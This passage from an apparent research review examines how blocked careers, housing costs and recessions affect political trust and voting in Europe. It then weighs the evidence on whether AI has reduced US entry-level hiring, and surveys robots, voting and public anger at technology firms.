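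The Italian study by Urbinati and colleagues looks at first like a counterexample. Its introduction states that unemployed people tended to trust the government and the EU more than employed people did. Its own results show the opposite. These are the average scores, apparently on a five-point scale:

| | Employed men | Unemployed men | Employed women | Unemployed women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the government | 2.74 | 2.51 | 2.73 | 2.46 |
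| Trust in the EU | 3.47 | 3.28 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Trust in the president | 3.26 | 2.90 | 3.30 | 3.03 |

All of these gaps are statistically significant except the one between women on the EU. The discussion of the results also describes the unemployed as less trusting, so the sentence in the introduction is almost certainly a mistake. Unemployed men also cared more about protecting traditional values and were less convinced that immigrants improve the country.

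The study by Urbinati and colleagues is weak evidence either way. They recruited volunteers through a Facebook app. About 64,000 people opened it, but only 1,114 of those included in the study answered the political questions. These respondents were aged up to 44, and four-fifths of the full sample had jobs. After adjusting for sex and region, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between people with and without work on any of the eight political opinions they measured. Some of the gap in trust may therefore arise because unemployment and distrust are both higher in the south of Italy. The app also ran from 2016 to 2019, and Five Star was in government from June 2018, so distrusting the government did not mean the same thing throughout.

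### Falling short of one's upbringing

Germany had little unemployment in these years, but the far right still entered its parliament in 2017. In *Disappointed Expectations*, Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022) think this is partly because more people now fall short of the social standing their childhood led them to expect. They argue that most people born just after the Second World War did better than their parents, and that this became harder as factory and office jobs disappeared, partly because of automation.

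They measured disappointment with a large German household survey that has followed families for decades. It works in three steps.

1. They trained a machine-learning model on earlier rounds of the survey to predict a person's occupational status from the father's job, education and status, and from facts about the person's own youth, such as region and school grades. The status index combines the typical education and income of each occupation.
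2. They used the model to predict the status of each person in the 2018 round.
3. They subtracted the status each person had actually reached. A positive result means that the person had fallen short.

Suppose two men both work as office clerks, a job that scores 45 on the index. One is a lawyer's son, and the model predicted 65 for him, so he is 20 points below his expected score. The other is a factory worker's son with a predicted score of 38, so he is 7 points above his. Unemployment figures and wage comparisons would not show this difference.

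Kurer and van Staalduinen then looked at whether and how some 5,900 people voted in the 2017 election, allowing for their current income, education and other differences. Their estimates imply that someone like the lawyer's son would be 1.5 percentage points more likely not to vote and 2.3 points more likely to vote for either the radical-left Die Linke or the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). He would be 3.5 points less likely to vote for a mainstream party. About 14% of people in the survey voted for one of the radical parties, so the difference is noticeable but not large.

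Disappointed voters whose fathers had low- or middle-skilled jobs tended to choose the AfD, while those with high-status fathers leaned towards Die Linke, although the second finding is imprecise. Kurer and van Staalduinen explain the difference by what each group misses. A factory worker's child can imagine returning to an economy that rewarded people without degrees. A doctor's child with a degree and a poorly paid job in the arts has less reason to want the past back, and may prefer a different economic system. Falling short of expectations had no clear effect on whether women voted for radical parties. Women had generally done better than earlier generations of women, which may soften the disappointment, and a father's job may be a poor measure of what they expected.

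The measure of disappointment assumes that people expect what the model predicts. Kurer and van Staalduinen checked this with a group whom the survey had asked at 17 what career they wanted, and disappointment measured from those ambitions closely matched the model's version. The prediction is roughly the average outcome for people with a similar start in life, so about as many people exceed it as fall short. The study can therefore show that disappointed people vote differently, but the claim that there are more of them than before rests on other research into social mobility. People who had always disliked mainstream politics might also have had worse careers, and data from a single election can't rule that out.

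In *The link between downward class mobility and far-right support*, Gugshvili, Halikiopoulou and Vlandas find that falling below one's parents' class had the strongest effect on far-right support when the fall was from the highest class to the lowest, and in societies where few people had fallen. If so, a country where decline becomes common may have more disappointed voters, each of whom reacts less strongly. Kurer and van Staalduinen also expect reactions to weaken over time, since people who grow up with poor prospects will probably expect less.

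### Housing as a separate milestone

Young people who find a job may still be unable to leave home. In 2024 they left their parents' household at an average age of about 30 in Spain and Italy and nearly 31 in Greece, compared with 26 across the EU and 21 in Finland, according to Eurostat. Southern Europeans also left home late before the crisis, so the crisis explains only part of the gap.

Using detailed data on house prices in the United Kingdom and France, Adler and Ansell (2020) found in *Housing and populism* that support for leaving the EU and for Marine Le Pen, the French far-right leader, was higher where homes were cheap, even within small districts. They argue that people in areas that have missed out on rising property wealth turn against the parties in power.

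Owning a home that is worth too little to let you move is a different grievance from being unable to buy one. A man of 55 might own a house in a declining town but be unable to afford one anywhere with better jobs, while a woman of 28 who rents a room in London for half her pay might be unable to save a deposit. The findings on house prices describe places like his. Londoners voted heavily to remain in the EU, as did most young voters, although young Londoners found it especially hard to buy a home. The study therefore does not support the idea that young people locked out of ownership drove the vote for Brexit. Its data describe places, so they can't show how either of these two people would have voted.

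In *Rental Market Risk and Radical Right Support*, Abou-Chadi, Cohen and Kurer (2024) linked local rents to responses to a German household survey and found that rising rents increased support for the AfD among lower-income tenants. This is better evidence than a comparison of districts because it follows individuals. However, it covers tenants of all ages, including many long-standing ones who fear losing a home they already have.

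Anger about high rents has probably also helped the left among young German voters, though nobody has yet measured how much. Die Linke made rent caps central to its campaign in the federal election of February 2025 and, according to exit polls, won about 25% of voters aged 18 to 24, compared with 9% of all voters. The AfD came second in that age group with about 21%. The exit polls do not show how many of these young voters rented, and Die Linke also gained from a skilful social media campaign and from anger at the conservatives for accepting the AfD's votes in parliament that January.

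### Whether a recession shapes beliefs for life

The Europeans who entered the job market in these years may still feel the effects in middle age. The evidence usually cited is *Growing Up in a Recession* (Giuliano and Spilimbergo, 2014), which mainly studies the United States. It relies mostly on the General Social Survey, which has recorded Americans' opinions since 1972, along with where they lived at 16. Recessions hit some regions much harder than others, so Giuliano and Spilimbergo could compare people of the same age, interviewed in the same year, who differed in whether their region had a severe recession when they were between 18 and 25.

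People who had lived through a recession in early adulthood were more likely to think that success depends on luck rather than effort, to favour government help for the poor, and to vote for the left. These differences lasted for many years, and recessions at other ages did not have the same effect. Data from 37 countries gave similar results.

The study compares people who grew up in different places, so it counts those who kept their jobs throughout a recession along with those who lost them. It measures the effect of coming of age in a recession rather than of having one's own career blocked. Voting for an established left-wing party is also very different from occupying a square. Algan and colleagues cite the study as a reason to fear permanent damage to Europeans' trust in institutions, but this is an extrapolation, because the study is mostly about views on luck and redistribution.

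Later research has made the direction of the effect less certain. Carreri and Teso, in *Economic Recessions and Congressional Preferences for Redistribution*, examined votes in the US Congress and found that politicians who lived through a recession in early adulthood were more conservative on redistribution than colleagues from the same party. People who reach Congress have done unusually well, so they may have concluded that hard work overcomes bad luck. Giuliano and Spilimbergo reviewed the field in *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs* (2024) and still found that shocks in early adulthood had the strongest and longest effects, but they concluded that bad economic shocks generally move people to the right.

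Spain's experience suggests that party loyalty may fade much faster than beliefs. Spaniards who were between 18 and 25 when youth unemployment peaked in 2013 are now in their thirties. Podemos, the party that grew out of their generation's protests, won only about 3% of the vote in the 2024 European election.

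## Entry-level jobs and AI in the United States, 2022–2026

American graduates in 2026 are looking for work in a far better job market than young Spaniards faced in 2013. Their unemployment rate was 5.2% in the third quarter, its lowest for more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). The figure, from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, covers people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Yet many graduates believe that AI has taken the jobs in which they expected to start. The evidence that entry-level jobs have become scarcer is much better than the evidence that AI is the reason.

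### Recent graduates and all workers

In the 1990s and early 2000s, recent graduates typically had a lower unemployment rate than all workers, as Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) notes. In June 2026 their rate was 5.7%, against 4.1% for all workers, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, dates the reversal to early 2019 and describes the gap as the widest on record. Generative AI may have widened the gap but can't have opened it, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly four years after the reversal began. The graduates' rate was 3.6% in March 2019 and 5.6% in March 2026, according to the New York Fed (2026).

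Graduates have also lost some of their unemployment advantage over other young people, but part of that loss is an artefact of how governments count the unemployed. The official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, which makes the rate for non-graduates look better than it is. Waldron, in *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, reports that between 2006 and 2025 the share of young people without degrees who were working or looking for work fell by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for young graduates.

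The New York Fed also counts graduates as underemployed if their jobs don't usually require a degree, whatever hours they work. By this measure, 42.5% were underemployed in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than in the previous quarter. The figure is a poor indicator of a sudden blockage because a rate of about 40% was normal long before ChatGPT, and some graduates use such jobs to gain experience before moving on.

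### The payroll records

The best-known evidence that AI has reduced entry-level employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP's records to track employment by age and occupation, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026. The extended data cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that have been in the data since January 2021.

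1. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that current AI systems can do or speed up, and divided them into five groups. Software development and customer service rank high, and nursing assistance ranks low.
2. They counted the employees of each age in each group every month.
3. They compared each count with its level in November 2022.

Between 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10%. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, about 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers in exposed jobs, and total employment at these firms rose by 6%.

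The paper's headline estimate of the relative fall in employment among the youngest workers in exposed jobs was 13% in the first version, in August 2025, and 16% in the November version. Both figures come from a stricter comparison than a simple count of workers. If a software company stops all recruitment because borrowing has become expensive, a simple count would show fewer young programmers, and the fall might be wrongly attributed to AI. The stricter method compares the company's young programmers with its young employees in less exposed jobs in the same month, which removes the effect of the general cut. In the November version, only the youngest workers showed a large relative fall by this method. The 16% looks slightly overstated, since the paper gives the underlying estimate as 15 log points, or a fall of about 14%.

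The 2026 revision leads with the simple count instead. By that measure the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% a year later, a smaller increase than the move from 13% to 19% suggests. The within-firm estimates still point to a fall for young workers in exposed jobs, but they became more sensitive to how the calculation was set up after the researchers improved their matching of job titles to exposure ratings. This weakens the evidence, because the within-firm comparison was the best protection against the possibility that exposed young people happened to work for troubled companies.

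ADP's clients may also be unusual, and larger firms and exposed occupations are over-represented in the sample. Between 2022 and 2024 the employment gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 percentage points in the payroll data but about two points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, trace most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to changes in how the bureau weights its survey. The 19% figure describes the firms in the sample well but may not hold for the country as a whole.

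The best reason to suspect AI is that young people's employment fell more in occupations where people more often use AI to do tasks for them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, publishes data on whether people use Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 10% more for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's use of AI to do the task, and this link weakened steadily with age. Use of AI as a helper had no clear link with young people's employment, and a slightly positive one for workers over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think AI is good at the knowledge people get from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn from experience.

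### Fewer openings rather than more dismissals

Since 2022, young workers in jobs exposed to AI have become less likely to leave or lose them. The gap in young people's employment between exposed and less exposed jobs comes entirely from hiring, so those harmed are mostly people who were never hired.

A Harvard working paper by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, based on 62 million workers, found the same pattern by comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that junior hiring at the adopters fell nearly 8% within six quarters, without layoffs. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) instead describes the outcome as junior employment, which fell relative to senior employment mainly because hiring slowed. If the 8% refers to the number of junior staff, hiring must have fallen by more. For example, a firm with 100 juniors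 that normally replaces 45 of them over six quarters would end up with 92 if it hired only 37, which is 18% fewer.

Some researchers argue that part of the apparent loss of junior jobs comes from the general hiring slowdown. When a company stops hiring, its junior staff gain seniority and nobody replaces them, so their number falls even if the company never meant to cut junior jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that a slowdown hits people at the start of their careers hardest, but they found a similar divergence among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where hiring patterns in AI-exposed and unexposed work are more alike.

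Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) come closest to studying people who prepared for a particular path. Their Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption*, rates each college major by the AI exposure of the jobs its graduates took before ChatGPT, then follows later graduates' employment and earnings. Like the comparison of Chinese prefectures by exam quota, it ranks people by how much they stood to lose. Among new graduates from the most exposed majors, employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Majors that lead to exposed jobs also tend to lead to jobs people can do from home, so the study can't fully separate the effects of AI from those of remote work.

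### Studies that find little or no effect

The Budget Lab at Yale University has looked for signs of AI in the mix of occupations across the whole workforce. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change began before AI was common at work. It found no relationship between exposure to AI and employment or unemployment. A June 2026 summary in Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports much the same.

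These results conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up under 10% of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups. Even if the 19% shortfall held nationally, it would amount to about 1% of all jobs, which could easily go unnoticed in data on the whole workforce.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied new entrants using the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate. They focused on June, July and August, when many graduates enter the job market and their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump in summer 2026 compared with the four previous summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people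 without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching added almost two points to the rate, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026, the first year in which Fairlie and Wu expected AI use at work to be widespread enough to detect an effect. It is weaker evidence against a gradual decline, because three of the four comparison summers came after ChatGPT's release, so damage that built up in those years would be part of the baseline. A graduate who trained as a programmer and now manages a shop would also count as employed, but she would be missing from the payroll data on workers in AI-exposed jobs, so both studies could be right.

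Another objection is that heavy users of AI are hiring. The accounting software firm Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs compared AI spending and staff numbers at more than 21,000 firms. Entry-level staff grew by 12% in the two years after adoption at the firms that invested most, NPR reports. The economist Anders Humlum thinks this is hard to square with AI replacing juniors. But firms with money to spend on AI may have been growing already, and would probably have hired more juniors even without it. The Harvard comparison has the opposite weakness, since firms that wanted to cut costs may have adopted AI sooner. Neither comparison shows what the same firms would have done without AI.

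### What a survey of lost jobs misses

In the summer of 2026, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 employed Americans whether they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 3% said yes and 95% said no, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 9% said they had received a promotion related to AI. Three per cent of American workers is almost five million people, although with a sample this small the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 4%.

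The survey covered only people with jobs, as Dixon acknowledges, so it left out anyone who had lost one and not found another. It would also miss most of the harm that the payroll data suggest. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how an employer can shrink its entry-level staff by not filling posts when people leave. Suppose a firm has 20 junior analysts and five leave each year for better jobs. If it replaces none of them, it has no junior analysts after four years and has dismissed nobody. The 20 who left would truthfully say that AI had not taken their jobs, and the 20 graduates who would have replaced them would have no lost job to report and would not have been told that the posts had existed.

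NPR interviewed Irene Chang, an industrial engineering graduate, in August 2026. She had sent about 450 applications in a year and had 19 interviews but no offers. She was not eligible for Dixon's survey because she was unemployed. If she had taken a café job the week before, she would have been eligible but would have had to answer no.

### Interest rates, over-hiring, remote work and more graduates

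Several other changes affected the job market at about the time ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of them as alternative explanations by comparing occupations with similar exposure to each. The table gives the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least AI-exposed fifth, between November 2022 and June 2026.

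| Allowing for | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Neither of the last two estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level.

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, but the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate the effect of higher rates on office work. However, rates have since come down, and the gap has continued to widen.

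**Over-hiring** in 2021 and 2022 is a more serious rival explanation. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, describes a historically rapid expansion of high-tech industries in the early 2020s, followed by some softening. A correction would hit young workers first, as it did in Japan after 1991. But the gap barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms. By November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs had also lost all the ground they gained during the pandemic, and they then fell about 17 points further. A correction alone should have stopped near the pre-pandemic level.

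Remote work is the explanation sceptics favour most. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, estimate that it accounts for 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. The rise was in occupations that people can do from home, such as software engineering, where young graduates' unemployment increased by almost a percentage point while older workers' fell slightly. In jobs that require attendance, young workers returned to their earlier position soon after 2020. Managers have good reason not to hire beginners they can't easily train from a distance. At one large company, employees who sat near their colleagues received more feedback, and managers filled places on scattered teams with experienced people even after the offices reopened.

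The 64% is a rough estimate, and the change it explains is small. Unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, so remote work would explain about four-tenths of a point. The calculation also stops in 2024. Lambert and Schindler, at the London School of Economics, likewise found that remote work influenced early-career hiring in four countries more clearly than AI did, as Michigan Public's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026) reports. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their method on the payroll data and still found a link with AI. Few occupations are both easy to do from home and unexposed to AI, so there are few cases that could separate the two effects.

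The steady widening of the gap fits remote work as well as it fits AI, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat it as a point in favour of a lasting cause such as AI. Suppose firms used to hire 100 people aged 22 each year and so employed 400 aged 22 to 25. If they permanently cut hiring to 80 a year, the group would shrink to 380, 360, 340 and then 320 as smaller intakes replaced larger ones. The gap would widen for four years and then stop widening. If it keeps growing well into 2027, a one-off shift to remote work will be a much less convincing explanation.

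An increase in the number of graduates looking for work could raise their unemployment even if no employer cut back. NewsNation's *Recent college graduates increasingly unemployed, research finds* quotes researchers at Oxford Economics, a consultancy, who blame a change in technology hiring and strong growth in the number of candidates. The growth in candidates may explain some of the unemployment, but it doesn't explain why the number of young people employed in jobs exposed to AI fell by 11%, because extra candidates should not reduce the number of jobs.

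Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees reduces the estimate more than any other adjustment in the table. If graduate jobs suffered for some reason unrelated to AI, such as pandemic schooling that left graduates less prepared, the smaller estimate is right. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. EPI objects that unemployment also rose among young non-graduates, which suggests a weak job market rather than AI. However, in the payroll data, employment of young workers also fell in the most exposed occupations with few graduates, which include clerical work. The effect of AI is probably somewhere between zero and the full gap, and the evidence does not narrow that range much further.

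### Measured harm and believed harm

Americans believe AI does far more harm to employment than researchers have been able to measure. In a 2026 survey by the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field, NPR reports. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, more than 70% of Americans said they worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, according to Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don't Blame AI* (2025).

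Some of the difference comes from the questions asked. Dixon asked about jobs people had already lost, while Reuters/Ipsos asked about the future, which also worries many economists. Humlum, Brynjolfsson and David Deming, who prefers the remote-work explanation, disagree about the present job market, but all three signed an open letter in July 2026 warning of possible widespread job losses. The ZipRecruiter answers could also be right even if AI has eliminated no jobs, if graduates were thinking of software that screens their applications.

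Survey answers also depend on whether people report what they were told or what they suspect. SmarterArticles reports that in a February 2026 Gallup survey, 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason for their layoff. In a smaller commercial poll of laid-off workers in July 2026, 53% believed AI or automation had contributed, but only 22% said their employer had confirmed it.

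Applicants have little evidence of whether AI is reducing hiring, because employers rarely explain why they did not advertise a job. They often hear about AI's effects from people with a reason to mention it. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Axios cites a survey in which almost 60% of hiring managers said they blamed AI for layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better to investors and others with a stake in the company.

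## Anger at technology firms: who protests, votes or attacks

Robots replaced many factory workers in the United States and Europe well before chatbots existed, and several studies find that this changed how people voted. These voters turned mainly against imports and immigrants and seldom blamed the robots, so today's anger at AI companies is a change that needs explaining.

### Robots and votes before generative AI

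Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots helped Donald Trump win the 2016 presidential election. There are no counts of robots by county, so they estimated how many had arrived in each of 722 local labour markets from its mix of industries in 2011, assuming that each industry added robots at its national rate until 2015. A town with many car factories therefore gets a higher estimate than a university town. They compared these estimates with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016.

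The Republican share of the vote rose more in counties where robots had spread faster. If counties are ranked by the speed of that spread, the rise was 1.3 percentage points larger in a county three-quarters of the way up the ranking than in one a quarter of the way up. The difference falls to about 0.4 points after allowing for education, race, manufacturing, Chinese imports and differences between states.

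The study is best known for claiming that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and the presidency if robots had hardly spread after 2011, but this result depends on which estimate is used. Frey and colleagues used an instrumental variable based on each area's industries in 1980, which makes the effect 2.4 times larger than the ordinary estimate does. Even then, Clinton wins Pennsylvania by only 0.01 percentage points. With the ordinary estimate, Trump would have lost Michigan but kept Pennsylvania by about 0.4 points and Wisconsin by about 0.3, and he would still have become president. A second instrument, based on robots in European factories, gives an effect five times larger than the first instrument does, but its F-statistic of 1 means it is too weak to be informative. Robots probably won Trump some votes in the industrial Midwest, but it is doubtful that they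 decided the election.

These results describe counties rather than individual voters. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, used survey data on individuals in 13 western European countries. A person's current job is a misleading guide to whether robots have harmed him, because a man who lost an assembly-line job and now drives a van looks safe from them. The researchers therefore estimated which jobs someone like him would have held before robots spread, and combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast his country was adopting robots.

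People with higher exposure by this measure were more likely to support the radical right, even after accounting for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalisation. The measure suits the study of blocked careers unusually well because it counts as exposed a 25-year-old man who would once have followed his father into a factory that no longer recruits, even though he has never lost a job. But the average effect also includes 50-year-old men who did lose one, so it can't show that the young reacted more strongly.

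Colantone thought the politics of robots might be easier to manage than the politics of trade. He told Bocconi University that imports had ruined whole industrial districts, whereas firms that install robots tend to prosper, which gives governments gains to redistribute.

### Why voters blamed foreigners

When a large American election survey asked people in 2016 to name the most important problem facing the country, three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology (Wu 2021, *Misattributed blame?*). Wu also found that workers in the jobs most likely to be automated had about 60% higher odds of wanting tighter limits on immigration than similar workers in the jobs least likely to be automated, and about 40% higher odds of opposing new trade agreements.

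The pattern also held among people whose work cannot be done from abroad, such as waiters. This is the study's best evidence that people were blaming the wrong cause, because foreign competition is unlikely to explain these workers' opposition to trade. It is still a correlation from one survey, and people in routine jobs may have disliked trade for reasons that Wu could not measure.

Wu suggests that politicians find it harder to turn voters against machines than against immigrants or foreign workers. They can describe immigrants and foreign workers as rivals and propose a wall or a tariff, but few people want to give up cash machines to save bank tellers' jobs. People also tend to think automation will affect somebody else. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, add that economic nationalists hesitate to restrict industries in which their own country leads.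 If they are right, American nationalists should find it hard to campaign against AI.

Mutz (2021), in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, ran two experiments that varied whether people attributed lost factory jobs to trade or to automation. The explanation people accepted changed their support for trade, how strong their negative feelings were, and their belief that tariffs could bring the jobs back. Blaming trade for even a single lost job also made white Americans more inclined to think their nation superior.

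General information about automation seems to have much less effect. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told people in three studies that machines threatened more jobs than immigration or trade did. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that their views on immigration and trade did not change. Perhaps people redirect their anger only when they hear about a particular loss and someone responsible for it.

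Millions of people know the name of the generative AI chatbot they use and of the man who runs the company behind it, whereas a factory robot has no famous owner. These men also predicted the job losses. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going away, full stop", and more recently that "jobs doomerism is likely long-term wrong", according to Wilkins, in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis, Will the Public Explode*. Many graduates evidently believed his earlier prediction.

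### San Francisco's buses

Technology firms had already provoked protests in a city where jobs were plentiful. On 9 December 2013 activists in San Francisco blocked a private coach that took Google employees to work in Silicon Valley, delaying it for about half an hour. Over the following months protesters blocked more coaches, including Apple's, and in Oakland someone broke a coach window.

The organisers had a simple complaint, that the coaches used public bus stops without paying, but their main grievance was housing. Evictions under the Ellis Act, a Californian law that lets landlords evict all of a building's tenants if they stop renting it out, rose from 43 in 2010 to 116 in 2013. These numbers were small for a city of more than 800,000 people, but rents were rising fast, and many tenants who had received no eviction notice feared they would be next.

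Long-standing tenants and housing campaigners led the protests. Few of them wanted a job at Google, and unemployment in the city was falling. They objected because the firms were hiring so many well-paid, mostly young people who could outbid everyone else for a flat. The protesters, whose own milestones were blocked, stood in the road in front of coaches carrying employees whose careers were going well.

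The firms were partly to blame for high rents, because their recruitment increased demand for homes. But San Francisco had also allowed very little building for decades, and buses were easier for protesters to target than the city council. In January 2014 the city's transport agency agreed to charge a dollar each time a coach used a stop, which addressed the complaint about bus stops but not rents.

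### What the polls ask

The Harvard Youth Poll of Americans aged 18 to 29 found in autumn 2025 that 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, more than said so of immigration or of companies moving work abroad. That is a far higher share than the three answers in 3,650, but comparing the two surveys exaggerates the change, because it is much easier to agree that AI is a threat when a pollster mentions it than to think of it unprompted.

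In Gallup's polling of Generation Z, which includes teenagers still at school, the share who said AI made them feel angry rose by nine points in a year to 31%, Axios reports. Excitement fell by 14 points to 22% and hopefulness by nine points to 18%. Among those who used AI every day, excitement fell by 18 points, so unfamiliarity can't be the reason. But the poll measured feelings about AI, and people can be angry about it for reasons other than a closed career. A pupil might be angry that classmates cheat with it, and an illustrator that companies trained it on her drawings.

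British surveys allow a comparison between students and the general public. In April 2026 Opinium polled 2,000 adults and, separately, 1,000 university students for King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026).

| | Public | University students |
|---|---|---|
| AI is positive for humanity | 24% | 43% |
| AI is positive for the UK | 28% | 47% |
| Mass job losses from AI would be worse than a normal recession | 50% | 56% |
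| AI is the main cause of the fall in entry-level vacancies | 10% | 19% |
| AI will eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest | 22% | 34% |

Students were more worried than the public about AI's effect on work, but they were also much more favourable to AI, and three-quarters of them used it at least a few times a month. This combination is hard to reconcile with predictions of a youth revolt against the technology. Male students were the most enthusiastic group, with 52% thinking AI was positive for humanity, compared with 39% of female students. Young men have also supplied most of the recruits to violent movements such as the early Nazi Party.

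People were also less worried about themselves than about the country. Sixty-nine per cent of British workers worried about the economic effects of job losses, but 55% were not worried about losing their own job to AI. Graduates were more worried than non-graduates (45% against 34%). The psychological bias that Wu describes has persisted since chatbots arrived, though a 22-year-old without a job has less reason to feel safe than a 50-year-old with a permanent post.

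Age makes a clearer difference among people in work. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the research. Workers aged 41 and under thought it more likely that AI would replace them than older workers did. Among people who worked mainly for the money, the figures were 38% for the younger group and 23% for the older.

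Support for regulation, by contrast, is common among the general public, not just the young. Two-thirds of the British public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, and 53% supported a tax on firms that replace workers with AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of American adults worried more that their government would regulate AI too little than too much.

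These headline figures don't separate young people with jobs from those without. That comparison undermined the popular account of the Arab uprisings. Without it, a poll can show that a generation is anxious, but not that blocked careers caused the anxiety.

### When people read that AI will take jobs

Experiments can test whether news of job losses changes political behaviour by randomly assigning who reads it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. Some read a statement by a fictional politician who predicted that automation and AI would destroy jobs and make work worse. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or nothing.

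The next question was "Should politicians intervene on automation/AI?" Of those who had read nothing, 64% said yes. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 points and made readers 12 points more likely to mention job losses when giving their reasons, but it did not make them more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements made readers about three points less willing to sign, apparently because each gave some people a reason to feel less strongly.

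Battiston and colleagues also invited participants to sign a real petition on Change.org. About 43% of the sample said they would sign one, but only around 3% did. The gap is a useful measure of how often intentions lead to action, although the link came at the end of a long questionnaire, when many people would have wanted to leave. Most signers chose the balanced petition, while 36% chose the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people a couple of months later, the effects on policy opinions had disappeared.

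Politicians' statements about AI increased polarisation among people who were not in work, education or training. Battiston and colleagues measured polarisation by how many people chose either of two opposing petitions rather than the balanced one. This could mean that people without job prospects respond more sharply to politicians who talk about AI. But polarisation also increased among people over 65, few of whom are looking for a first job, so blocked careers may not explain the result.

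Such news may even discourage people. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) draws on a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Most thought AI was replacing jobs rather than creating them, and those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in politics. The researchers' experiments in Britain and the United States pointed the same way, which makes it less likely that people who already distrusted politics were simply gloomier about AI too. This disillusioned withdrawal is closer to what happened in Marienthal than to the occupation of Madrid's squares.

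Golin and Rauh found that workers who learned how likely a machine was to replace them said they were more willing to join a union, especially if the risk was higher than they had thought. They were no more willing to retrain or change occupation. Unions do little, however, for graduates who have not found work.

### Insiders with exposed jobs

*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which uses surveys and experiments from western Europe, finds that workers with high AI exposure were less likely than others to support redistribution, the left or the populist right. Many expected AI to make them more productive and better paid. Voters harmed by robots, by contrast, moved towards the radical right.

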